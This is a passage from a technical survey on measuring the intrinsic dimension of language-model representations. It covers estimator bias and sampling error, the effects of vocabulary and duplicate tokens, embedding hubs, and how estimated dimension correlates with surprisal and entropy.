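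The dimension also followed the course of two longer training runs. In a model that tracks what a user wants from a dialogue, held-out loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but accuracy kept improving until around 25,000. The mean dimension kept falling and levelled off at about the same point as accuracy. In an emotion classifier, the dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the data, then crept up to about 8 while held-out loss rose sharply. However, an accuracy score that weights all emotions equally kept improving for about three passes.

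These results are averages over a corpus, from models that are small by current standards. Ruppik and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between architectures, and they leave the link between a token's meaning and its dimension to future work. Their experiments do not relate the dimension around a token to its surprisal or to the truth of a statement.

### Vocabulary and the change of regime

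Clouds of the same kind and size can contain different numbers of distinct words. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured how this affects the estimated dimension.

One experiment used eleven data sets of N = 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to end in a chosen noun with at least three full sentences before it. The number of distinct final nouns, n, rose from 1 in the first data set to 10,000 in the last, where every passage ended in a different noun. In every data set, the preceding sentences differed from passage to passage. The dimension estimates came from applying GRIDE to the last hidden states of Qwen3-8B. GRIDE uses two neighbours of each point, with ranks k/2 and k, and k ranged from 16 to 512.

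Adding nouns to the vocabulary lowered the estimated dimension when the data set had few nouns, but raised it when there were already many, until the estimate levelled off.

The explanation rests on a count. Hidden states of one word in different contexts tend to lie closer together than those of different words. Each noun has m = N/n samples, so a token has m − 1 others with the same final word. If k is smaller than m, the whole neighbourhood can consist of one word, and the estimate measures how that word's hidden state varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once k reaches m, the k-th neighbour has to be a different word. That happens at

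$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

When k/2 also reaches m, both neighbours are other words. The estimate is then in the global regime, where it measures how the nouns are positioned relative to one another.

Take k = 64. The change should begin at 10,000/64, or about 156 nouns. If each word forms a perfect cluster, the data set just below that number and the next two above it look like this:

| Distinct nouns | Other samples of the same noun | 32nd neighbour | 64th neighbour |
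|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 250 | 39 | Same noun | Different noun |
| 500 | 19 | Different noun | Different noun |

With 250 nouns, GRIDE compares a distance inside a word's cluster with a distance outside it, so the result describes neither the cluster nor the space around it. Osman and colleagues found one such data set at each value of k. Its dimension was low in the early layers and rose to the level of the high-dimension data sets by the last layers, with an extra late peak before that. Someone who had only this data set might mistake the peak for a stage in the model's processing.

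The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the estimates from all six values of k fell on one curve when plotted against k/m. The MLE changed regime at the same point. The change also occurred at that point in seven other models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and in a data set that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

Osman and colleagues also checked the clustering directly by measuring the share of a token's m − 1 nearest neighbours that end in the same word. In the early and middle layers this share was close to 1 in every data set. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied vocabularies. This is still far above chance (1 in 5,000 for 5,000 nouns), but other words now appear among the nearest neighbours even though there are enough tokens of the same word to fill all m − 1 places. An estimate made with a fixed cloud and a fixed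 k can therefore measure different things in the middle of a network and near its end.

The same count should matter in other point clouds, though Osman and colleagues tested only last tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, "the" might occur 50 times and a technical term once. With k = 4, the nearest neighbours of "the" can all be other occurrences of "the", while those of the technical term are all different words. An average over the prompt would then mix estimates from both kinds of neighbourhood. Data sets of answers have a similar problem if the right answers end in fewer distinct tokens than the wrong ones.

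### Nouns, prepositions and other parts of speech

Vocabulary can reverse a comparison of dimension between groups of words. Using 10,000 samples of each and k = 128, Osman and colleagues found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in nearly every layer. They say that Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta reported a similar gap earlier in 2026 without controlling for vocabulary.

But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 distinct words and the preposition sample about 43, which gives roughly 4 samples per noun and over 230 per preposition. At k = 128, the nouns were therefore in the global regime and the typical preposition was in the local one. Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 words of each kind and 400 samples per word, and prepositions now had the higher dimension. Both groups were in the local regime, so this result reflects how much a single word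 varies with its context. A preposition such as "of" could plausibly vary more than a noun because its contribution depends heavily on the words it connects.

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, compared parts of speech within single documents instead. They used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and four models, two of which read text in both directions. For each token they counted the neighbours in two balls, one inside the other, then averaged the counts for each part of speech. The neighbours could be any words in the document.

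Vallisa and colleagues looked mainly at the layers where the dimension rises and falls. Function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, tended to reach high dimensions in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives, and to fall again sooner. In Llama-3.2-3B, prepositions peaked first, at layer 4, and determiners and pronouns peaked at layer 9. The differences narrowed towards the last layers. They suggest that the model first allows for the many constructions a function word can appear in, then narrows them to one.

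They also trained a simple classifier on each token's LID at every layer and a measure of how the token's neighbours change between layers. With features from all four models, the classifier separated function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy. LID alone gave 85.0%, and a control that shuffled each token's features gave 59.3%.

The two papers don't contradict each other, since one compares how high the dimension is across last tokens and the other compares its timing within a document. Measuring every part of speech in the same cloud also removes one of the faults that Osman and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove the effect of repetition. A document of 1,200 words contains dozens of determiners, most of them "the" or "a", and usually only a few copies of any noun. Vallisa and colleagues did not match the parts of speech for how often their words repeat, so their classifier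 may partly be detecting how often a word recurs nearby. Comparing nouns and prepositions that occur equally often in a document would show how much the classifier relies on repetition.

### Identical hidden states

Before the first layer, the model maps every occurrence of a token to the same fixed point, as Schulte and Rügamer describe. Two occurrences of "the" are therefore at distance zero, unless the model adds a position vector at this stage, as GPT-2 does. A single zero distance makes the MLE zero. If the two nearest distances are both zero, the ratio in TwoNN is undefined.

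Removing duplicates, as Ruppik and colleagues do, makes the calculation possible but changes the point cloud. At the embedding layer (layer 0), all occurrences of "the" in the text become a single point. From the first layer on, attention to their different contexts separates them, so each counts as its own point. In a plot of dimension by layer, the value at layer 0 therefore comes from a smaller cloud than the later values and describes the distinct tokens in the text rather than their occurrences in context.

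Duplicates can also persist to the last layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first hidden state depends only on the first token. If every text in a corpus opens with the same start marker, the first hidden state is identical across texts at every layer. If the texts share a longer opening, such as a fixed instruction before each question, the hidden state of each token in that opening is also identical across texts.

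### Outlying first tokens

The first token of a text is often far from all the others. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a few coordinates in trained transformers are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical, and these large values are concentrated at a single position. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) finds the most extreme values at the first token in GPT-2 and other models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer already places first tokens in a separate region from later ones.

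The first token is far from all the others, so its distances to them are nearly equal and its estimated LID is very high. If its five nearest neighbours were at distances of 500, 500.5, 501, 501.5 and 502, the estimate would be about 400. In a text of 1,024 tokens where every other estimate is 10, the first token would raise the ordinary mean to 10.4, while the harmonic mean would stay at 10.0. The first token has little effect on the other tokens' estimates, because it is too far away to be among their nearest neighbours.

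Leaving out the first position is an easy remedy, but it may miss some outliers. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* links high attention on the first token to a hidden state with an unusually large norm, and finds that when one word is repeated many times, its later copies receive about as much attention as a first token does.

### Hubs of short vectors

The points can also come from a model's embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, regardless of context. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) counted the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance among each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. Tokens that needed fewer components tended to have neighbours related in meaning.

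*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) describes a problem with using small neighbourhoods in the embedding table. Some tokens have very short vectors, which lie near the origin. Suppose that most vectors have length 10 and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Two of them are then about 14.1 apart, but each is only about 10 from the short vectors. The same few short vectors are therefore the nearest neighbours of almost every token, and they form a hub. If a token's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10.00 and 10.02, the ratio of those distances alone gives a dimension of about 500.

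*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) used the MLE with k = 5 to show that the dimension of the embedding table grows with model size. Quemy reproduced the result for the Pythia models, with estimates rising from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Most of this growth came from the hub. After he removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates ran from about 10 to 17. Removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly, and putting back a quarter of the short vectors restored the original figures.

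The same test shows how strongly one token's dimension depends on the other tokens. In GPT-2, with k = 20, removing the short vectors lowered the median LID from 52 to 24 and reduced the estimate for 93.5% of the remaining tokens, even though their own vectors had not changed. Quemy also ran the test from *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* on 4,000 of GPT-2's tokens. The median dimension at small radius dropped from 507 to 41, but the number of tokens that failed the test only fell from three to two. The hub therefore explains the very high dimensions but not the failures.

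Scaling every vector to the same length usually works about as well as removing the short ones, but it didn't for GLM-4.7. That model has 485 vectors of almost zero length that all point the same way, so scaling gathered them at one spot. The resulting estimate was 90, compared with 18 after removing the short vectors.

Quemy measured only embedding tables, and it is not yet known whether similar hubs form among the hidden states of later layers. Anyone can check a cloud by repeating the estimate without the shortest tenth of its vectors.

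### Neighbours from later in the text

In a left-to-right model, later words can affect an earlier token's LID even though they can't affect its hidden state. When the cloud is a whole text, the neighbours of token 100 may come from tokens 101 to 1,024. The two points that lowered the estimate from 7.95 to 3.75 at the start of this section could be tokens the model wrote several paragraphs later.

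The full-text estimate can't serve as a warning signal during generation, because its value can change until the text is complete. It is also harder to compare with surprisal, which depends only on a token and what precedes it. If a surprising name recurs throughout the rest of a text, its later occurrences may become neighbours of the first one and change its LID, while its surprisal stays the same.

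Restricting the neighbours to earlier tokens would solve this problem, but the cloud would then grow with every token. Token 20 would have 19 candidates and token 1,000 would have 999, so a trend in dimension along the text could come from the size of the cloud alone. A reference cloud collected beforehand, from a corpus or from the last tokens of other answers, avoids both problems, and each new token can be scored as soon as the model has computed its hidden state.

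## Choosing the estimator and the sample size

Once the point cloud is settled, a researcher has to choose an estimator, a neighbourhood size k and a number of points N. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes points so far from the token that the estimator's assumptions fail. In a text of about a thousand tokens, only a narrow range of k avoids both problems.

### The sampling error of one token

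Even when the MLE's assumptions hold exactly, the estimate varies, because the k neighbours are a random sample. Denti and colleagues derive its distribution from the steps between successive neighbours. The logarithm of r_j/r_{j−1} has an exponential distribution with mean 1/((j − 1)d), and these logarithms are independent of one another. Multiplying each by j − 1 gives k − 1 independent exponential variables with the same mean, 1/d. Their total is the sum in the MLE formula:

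$$S = \sum_{j=2}^{k}(j-1)\log\frac{r_j}{r_{j-1}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}$$

The two sums are equal because the step from neighbour j − 1 to neighbour j appears in j − 1 of the terms on the right.

A total of k − 1 such variables has a gamma distribution, with density d^(k−1)·s^(k−2)·e^(−ds)/(k−2)!. Integrating 1/s and 1/s² against this density gives

$$E\left[\frac{1}{S}\right] = \frac{d}{k-2}, \qquad E\left[\frac{1}{S^2}\right] = \frac{d^2}{(k-2)(k-3)}$$

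The uncorrected estimate is (k − 1)/S, which is why it is too high on average by the factor (k − 1)/(k − 2). The corrected estimate, (k − 2)/S, has the right average, and its variance is

$$\frac{(k-2)^2\,d^2}{(k-2)(k-3)} - d^2 = \frac{d^2}{k-3}$$

The standard error is therefore 1/√(k − 3) of the true dimension, however high that dimension is.

| k | Excess of the uncorrected estimate | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Middle 90% of corrected estimates if d = 10 |
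|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 71% | 3.9 to 22.0 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 38% | 5.5 to 17.0 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 24% | 6.7 to 14.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% | 8.5 to 11.8 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 9.3 to 10.8 |

At k = 20, the difference between the estimates for two tokens of true dimension 10 has a standard error of 3.4, so tokens with estimates of 8 and 13 could easily have the same true dimension.

Most of this error averages out over a whole text, but nearby tokens share neighbours, so it shrinks more slowly than it would if each token's estimate were independent. Binnie and colleagues report Levina and Bickel's argument that a cloud of N points holds roughly N/k independent groups. With 1,024 tokens and k = 20, that gives about 51 independent neighbourhoods with 19 logarithms each, and a standard error of about 3%. Treating all 1,024 neighbourhoods as independent would understate the standard error as 0.7%.

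GRIDE's error depends on which neighbours it uses. When Denti and colleagues applied it to 10,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the estimates varied less with farther neighbours. The formula for GRIDE's density implies that the ratio of the fourth distance to the second carries nearly twice as much information about d as the ratio of the second to the first. For 1,024 independent ratios, the standard error is about 2.3% with the second and fourth neighbours and 3.1% with the first and second, as in TwoNN. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* obtains confidence intervals for GRIDE from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. These intervals cover only sampling error, so they can be very narrow even when the estimate is badly biased.

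### Neighbours from too far away

A larger k reduces sampling error but requires the density to be constant out to a more distant neighbour. Suppose a token lies in a tight cluster, with 30 other points within distance 1 and everything else at distance 10 or more. With k = 20, the estimate depends only on points in the cluster. With k = 41, each of the 30 cluster points contributes a logarithm of at least log 10, or about 2.3, so the sum of the 40 logarithms is at least 69. The uncorrected estimate then can't exceed 40/69, or about 0.58, even if the cluster has ten dimensions.

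Gradual changes in density cause smaller errors. If the density falls with distance from the token, the outer part of the ball contains too few points and the estimate is too low, while rising density makes it too high. The estimate is also too low if the ball extends past the edge of the data. Binnie and colleagues expected these errors to grow with k, but the errors did not always grow in their tests on artificial data.

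In theory, an estimate converges on the true dimension if the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. In a finite sample of N points, however, raising k also raises k/N. Twenty neighbours are 2% of a text of 1,024 tokens, whereas the 500 neighbours that Yin and colleagues used are 25% of their 2,000 answers.

In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours can be far away, even if they make up only a small share of the data. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, the 1% nearest to the centre extend to 63% of the ball's radius, and the nearest 25% extend to 87%. Collecting more data hardly helps, because it shrinks the neighbourhood's radius so slowly.

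### How far the density stays constant

Viswanathan and colleagues measured this distance with PAk (point-adaptive k-nearest neighbours). At a chosen confidence level, this method finds the largest neighbourhood around each token in which the density can be treated as constant. They applied it to six texts in every layer of Llama 3 8B and looked at the median and lower quartile over tokens. The typical limit was about 20 neighbours, so many tokens must have a lower limit.

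The LID of a single token, estimated within its own text, has a standard error of 24% at k = 20, even without other sources of error. Any k large enough to reduce this substantially would include neighbours from outside the region of constant density.

Noise of this size would also weaken the measured correlation between LID and surprisal across tokens. If the true dimensions of tokens also varied by 24%, half of the variance in the estimates would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42. A weak correlation across individual tokens is therefore poor evidence that LID and surprisal are unrelated.

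The limit of 20 comes from six texts of one length in one model, so applying it to last tokens or a corpus sample would require repeating the check there. A larger cloud might allow a larger k.

### The scan of GRIDE scales

An estimate for a whole text can use very small neighbourhoods, because it pools a ratio from every token. To find a range of scales where the estimate is stable, Viswanathan and colleagues scanned eight scales, each twice the one before, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. This led them to a range scaling of 4.

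A scaling of 4 uses no neighbour beyond the fourth, well within the limit of about 20, while a scaling of 256 reaches a quarter of the text. Choosing 4 is reasonable, but the choice is based on one text, a scientific paper. The stable range might be different for computer code or legal prose, which have many more repeated tokens. The main correlation with surprisal doesn't depend on using 4, since it also appears at scalings of 2 and 8, though it is weaker at 2.

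### The straight-line test

Viswanathan and colleagues used the same text to test whether distance ratios follow the Pareto law behind TwoNN. If they do, the plot of −log(1 − F) against log q is a straight line, where F is the share of distance ratios up to q. The plot was straight in all layers for the first and second neighbours. It was not straight for the second and fourth neighbours, the pair they used for their main results. They concluded that this pair needs a more sophisticated test.

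The bend isn't evidence of uneven density, because GRIDE's own formula predicts it. Integrating the density for this pair, 6d(q^d − 1)/q^(3d+1), from q upwards gives

$$P\left(\frac{r_4}{r_2} > q\right) = 3q^{-2d} - 2q^{-3d}$$

so the plot should follow

$$-\log(1 - F(q)) = 2d\log q - \log\left(3 - 2q^{-d}\right)$$

This curve leaves the origin with a slope of zero and steepens towards a slope of 2d. The expected heights of the two plots are as follows:

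| q^d | First and second neighbours | Second and fourth neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 3.15 |

The ratio of two neighbours' distances follows a Pareto law only when the neighbours are consecutive, so a straight line for the second and fourth would be a sign that something was wrong. For neighbours n and n + 1, Denti and colleagues show that the slope is n times d. Two plots could therefore replace the failed test. The ratios of the third distance to the second should give a line with slope 2d, and the ratios of the fourth to the third a line with slope 3d. If these slopes, divided by 2 and 3, disagree with the TwoNN estimate, the density or the dimension changes between the first neighbour and the fourth.

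The result for the first two neighbours is mildly reassuring. As Viswanathan and colleagues point out, a straight line is necessary for constant density. It isn't sufficient, though, and they tested only one text.

### A test on data of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a cloud of hidden states, so these checks can't show whether an estimate is right. Yin and colleagues therefore also ran the estimators on artificial data of known dimension. They placed 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the length of a hidden state in Llama-2-7B. One data set was a sphere of intrinsic dimension 10, and the other, which they call "norm", had intrinsic dimension 20. They tested both with and without added noise.

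| Data | True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| Norm | 20 | 17.54 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
| Norm with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 15.72 | 22.36 |

GeoMLE had the smallest average error, 1.1 dimensions, compared with 2.5 for TwoNN and 2.9 for the MLE, though TwoNN did slightly better than GeoMLE on the clean sphere and the noisy norm. A fourth method, based on the graph of nearest neighbours, gave unusable estimates of between 2 and 9.

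Without noise, TwoNN underestimated the dimension by 12% on both data sets, while the MLE underestimated it by 14% on the sphere and 22% on the norm data set. TwoNN's sampling error on 1,000 points is only about 3%, so most of its underestimate is bias. The bias becomes severe when the true dimension is well above 20.

Yin and colleagues argue that such errors matter little when the aim is to compare groups of answers rather than to find their true dimension. The table partly supports them, since every estimator ranked the 20-dimensional data above the 10-dimensional data. But noise raised the MLE on the sphere by 2.8 while the underlying dimension stayed at 10. In the same check on real answers, the MLE was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, by 3.1 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 2.1 on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. If the hidden states of wrong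 answers were noisier, a gap of that size could arise without any difference in the underlying dimension.

Noise also changes the estimates for real hidden states. *Less is More* added random noise to every coordinate of RoBERTa's last-layer vectors for a set of dialogues. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate changed the estimates by more than one dimension. At lower noise levels, the average of the local estimates was fairly stable and varied less than a single TwoNN estimate for the whole cloud.

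Each of the two artificial data sets has a simple shape and a constant intrinsic dimension, unlike most clouds of hidden states. Binnie and colleagues warn against relying on settings chosen to perform well on such benchmarks, because they often found these settings overfitted to the test data. The same risk arises if a researcher tries many values of k and keeps the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. That k needs testing on new answers, and it may not give the best estimate of the dimension.

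### Why the numbers are not interchangeable

All these estimators aim at the same quantity, but density changes, curvature and noise affect each of them differently. On CoQA, Yin and colleagues obtained these values from 1,000 samples:

| Answers | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.21 | 14.50 | 13.98 |
| Wrong | 17.79 | 16.62 | 16.10 |

Each column shows a higher dimension for wrong answers than for right ones. But the TwoNN value for right answers (16.21) is higher than the GeoMLE value for wrong answers (16.10), so someone who took these two values from separate studies and compared them would reach the opposite conclusion.

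Estimates made with different neighbour counts (k) or sample sizes (N) are also hard to compare. When Yin and colleagues varied both, the estimates for model answers ranged from 6 to 30. They fell as k grew, and at a fixed k they were lower for larger data sets. The radius of the neighbourhood can't explain both trends on its own, because raising k widens the neighbourhood and adding points shrinks it. Estimates may be lower for larger data sets because these contain more near-copies of each answer, and a few very close neighbours are enough to lower an estimate sharply.

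*Less is More* includes a sensitivity analysis that is a good example of how to check N. It enlarged the cloud from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 and repeated the estimate with five random draws at each size. It always averaged over the same first 10,000 tokens of a draw, so that only the surrounding tokens changed. The mean settled quickly, and it also became steadier as the number of texts rose from 2,000 to 16,000.

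They also varied the neighbourhood size. Smaller neighbourhoods gave a wider spread of estimated dimensions across tokens, which they take as a sign that different regions of the space have different dimensions. Sampling error would produce the same pattern even if every token had the same dimension, so the change in spread alone can't show that the dimensions differ.

For one set of dialogue tokens, half of the dimension estimates lay between about 5.5 and 8, with a median near 7. If each estimate used a neighbourhood of 128 points, as in most of the paper's experiments, its standard error would be about 9%, and sampling error alone would put half of the estimates between 6.6 and 7.4. The observed range is about three times as wide, so most of the variation must come from real differences between tokens, either in their dimension or in how badly their surroundings violate the estimator's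 assumptions.

### Text length

In a prompt-level estimate, the length of the text is the sample size. Twenty neighbours cover a fifth of a 100-token text but only 2% of a 1,000-token text. Making k a fixed share of the tokens would cause the sampling error to differ between the texts instead, because 2% of 100 tokens is only two neighbours. A longer text also repeats more words, so more of its tokens have other occurrences of the same word as their nearest neighbours. If surprising texts tended to be longer or shorter than predictable ones, their dimensions could differ for these reasons alone.

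Viswanathan and colleagues left out texts shorter than 1,024 tokens and cut the rest to that length, which makes texts comparable within a model. Comparisons between models are less exact because each tokenizer divides words differently, so 1,024 tokens cover different amounts of text.

They consider about 500 tokens necessary for a reliable estimate. Part of their evidence comes from a linear classifier they trained to separate malicious from harmless prompts, using the dimension of the prompt at each layer. On one data set, its accuracy was 97% for prompts of 500 to 600 tokens but only 79% for prompts of 100 to 200. A classifier based on the entropy of the predictions decoded at each layer reached 97% on those short prompts, so they contained enough information to classify them, but the dimension estimates had lost some of it. On another data set, the dimension classifier was 89% accurate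 even at 100 to 200 tokens, so a noisy estimate can be good enough when the groups are far apart.

### What to report and what to vary

A reader can only judge or repeat a dimension estimate if the study reports these settings:

- the layer, the source of the point cloud, its size N and the treatment of duplicates
- the length of the texts, and how the researchers cut them
- the estimator and its k (for GRIDE, the ranks of both neighbours)
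- for the MLE, whether the formula uses k − 1 or k − 2, and which mean combines the tokens
- the standard error, preferably from repeated random draws

The study should then change one setting at a time and show whether its conclusion holds:

- k, at several values inside the range where a density check supports the estimator
- N, for example by discarding half of the cloud at random while keeping k fixed
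- the estimator, including one that relies on different information, such as the angles in ESS
- the noise, by adding a small random amount to every coordinate and comparing the change with the reported effect

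## Checking the estimate against next-token surprise

The model's probabilities give a text's average surprisal exactly. If the estimated dimension of the text's hidden states rises and falls with average surprisal, the estimate must carry some information about how the model processes the text, even though nobody can check it against a true dimension.

### The correlation across texts

Viswanathan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B on their 2,244 texts from Pile-10K, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large training collection called the Pile. At every layer, they correlated each text's average surprisal with the logarithm of its prompt-level ID, estimated using GRIDE with the second and fourth neighbours. The logarithm is a sensible choice because the sampling error of these estimators is a fixed percentage of the dimension, so low and high estimates are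 about equally noisy on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation was positive and high in all four models from the early layers onwards. The p-values were below 0.01, but with this many texts even a correlation of 0.06 would reach that level, so the strength of the correlation matters more than its significance. The correlation also held at other GRIDE scales, and in Llama it appeared with TLE (20 neighbours) and ESS (10 neighbours) as well.

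For OPT-6.7B, the paper also reports Spearman correlations, which compare the texts' rankings in surprisal and dimension instead of the values. The correlation is 0.69 when the dimension is estimated from the first and second neighbours, and 0.73 when it is estimated from the fourth and eighth. Squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so the texts' ranks in surprisal account for about half of the variation in their ranks in dimension.

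### Whole data sets instead of single texts

In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) made an earlier comparison with the same model, but treated each data set as one observation. They assembled 28 data sets, including film reviews, tweets, news, Java code and Wikipedia articles. They took up to 50,000 sequences from each and represented every sequence by its last token. For each data set, they used ESS to estimate the dimension of these last-token representations at each layer and kept the highest value.

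Cheng and colleagues compared this dimension estimate with the data set's average perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means 3 bits per token, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The Spearman correlation was 0.51 for OPT-6.7B, 0.49 for OPT-1.3B and 0.66 for OPT-350M. They suggest that larger models may already be near the lowest dimension a data set allows, which would weaken the correlation. Dimension also predicted how well the models adapted to new data. In OPT-6.7B, its correlation with perplexity after fine-tuning was 0.73.

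Viswanathan and colleagues set their own results for OPT-6.7B beside the dataset-level ones:

| Each observation is | Estimator | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data set | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| A data set | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| A data set in one of several models | GRIDE, farther neighbours | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| A text | TwoNN | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| A text | GRIDE, fourth and eighth neighbours | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

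The −0.46 comes from later work by Cheng, Doimo and others. That figure pools several models and corpora, so it doesn't describe OPT-6.7B alone.

They conclude that prompt-level ID correlates more strongly with surprisal than dataset-level ID does. The two TwoNN rows support this. The dataset-level correlation of 0.13, based on 28 data sets, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.26 to 0.48, while the prompt-level correlation, based on 2,244 texts, has an interval of 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison with ESS is less clear, because the interval around its dataset-level correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.17 to 0.74 and so includes the prompt-level value of 0.69. Six of the 28 data sets were scrambled or randomised versions of others. In the Wikipedia data, such changes raised both dimension and perplexity, so these six probably make the dataset-level correlation stronger than it would be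 for ordinary text.

The negative figure could be chance, but there is a reason why a cloud of last tokens might behave differently from the tokens of one text. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, gave three models more or less of the text before the token to be predicted. For each context length they collected the last token's final hidden state from at least 10,000 samples and measured the entropy of the cloud, a measure of how widely its points spread. As the context grew, the cross-entropy loss fell and the entropy of the cloud rose. The two were almost perfectly linear, with correlations between −0.989 and −0.997. (The strongest excludes three outliers at very short contexts.)

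With more context, the model can distinguish texts in more ways and also predicts them better. The last-token representations can therefore vary widely even when surprisal is low. Shi and colleagues assume that the dimension of these representations rises with their entropy, but they measure only the entropy in their test.

### From hidden states to entropy

To explain the prompt-level correlation, Viswanathan and colleagues follow the calculation from the last hidden state to the model's prediction, using Llama for the measurements:

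1. A linear map turns each hidden state into logits, the scores that go into the softmax. Across texts, the log ID of the last layer and the log ID of the logits have a correlation of 0.98.
2. The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the probabilities have an entropy. The log ID of the logits has a correlation of 0.6 with the average contextual entropy.
3. Over a long text, average contextual entropy is close to average surprisal.

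The 0.98 is informative because a linear map can change the ratios of distances by stretching some directions more than others. The argument depends mainly on the link between logits and entropy, which is also its weakest part, since a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained.

For logits z₁ to z_V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, the entropy after the softmax is

$$S(z) = \log\sum_{v} e^{z_v} - \frac{\sum_{v} z_v e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

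The average contextual entropy of a text is the average of S over its tokens, so it depends on where the logits lie. Viswanathan and colleagues propose that the dimension of the region the logits occupy should affect this average, and they work out a toy case in which it does.

Suppose that K different tokens could come next and that the model's probability vectors are spread evenly over all the possible ones. These vectors fill a shape called a simplex, which is a line segment for K = 2 and a triangle for K = 3. The probability p of any one outcome then has density (K − 1)(1 − p)^(K−2), and the average of p^s is

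$$E[p^s] = \frac{\Gamma(1+s)\,\Gamma(K)}{\Gamma(K+s)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives the average of p log p. Multiplying by −K, because all K outcomes contribute equally, gives the expected entropy in nats:

$$E[S] = \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K = H_K - 1$$

Here H_K is the harmonic number, the sum of 1/j for j from 1 to K.

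| Outcomes K | Dimension of the simplex | Expected entropy | Highest possible entropy, log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 19 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 39 | 3.28 | 3.69 |

Each doubling of K adds nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the expected entropy, which approaches log K − 0.42 for large K. In this case, entropy does grow with the logarithm of the dimension.

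The paper calls K the dimension, but the simplex for K outcomes has K − 1 dimensions because the probabilities must add up to one. A simplex of dimension 10 therefore has an expected entropy of 2.02 nats rather than 1.93, which is a small correction. A more important limitation is that the toy case increases the number of possible tokens along with the dimension, whereas a language model's vocabulary is fixed.

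Dimension and entropy can vary separately even when the vocabulary is fixed. With 20 possible tokens, a short curve of probability vectors near the centre of the simplex has dimension 1, but its entropy is close to 3 nats everywhere because all 20 tokens are about equally likely. A small 19-dimensional cloud near one corner has an entropy close to zero because one token is almost certain. The toy case rules out such clouds by assuming that the probability vectors are spread evenly over the whole simplex. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof for realistic logits.

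### The same dimension with a different entropy

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the entropy without changing any ratio of distances. Suppose that the logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0:

| Multiplier | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

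Doubling every token's logits doubles every distance between tokens, so the estimated dimension stays the same, as in the worked example for the MLE. Users of language models rescale the logits whenever they adjust the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the model picks a token. Dimension alone can't determine entropy, because this rescaling can change the entropy without changing the estimated dimension.

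Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, in reply to Viswanathan and colleagues, and add two more. In the first, many tokens in an invented vocabulary have similar output vectors, and a single token has a vector that points the opposite way. When the hidden states point towards the similar vectors, predictions are nearly uniform and entropy is high. Reversing the sign of every hidden state keeps the shape of the cloud they form but gives the single token nearly all the probability, so entropy is low. The second argument compares a flat sheet of hidden states, which has dimension 2, with a very thin slab around it, which has dimension 3. The average entropy is almost the same for both.

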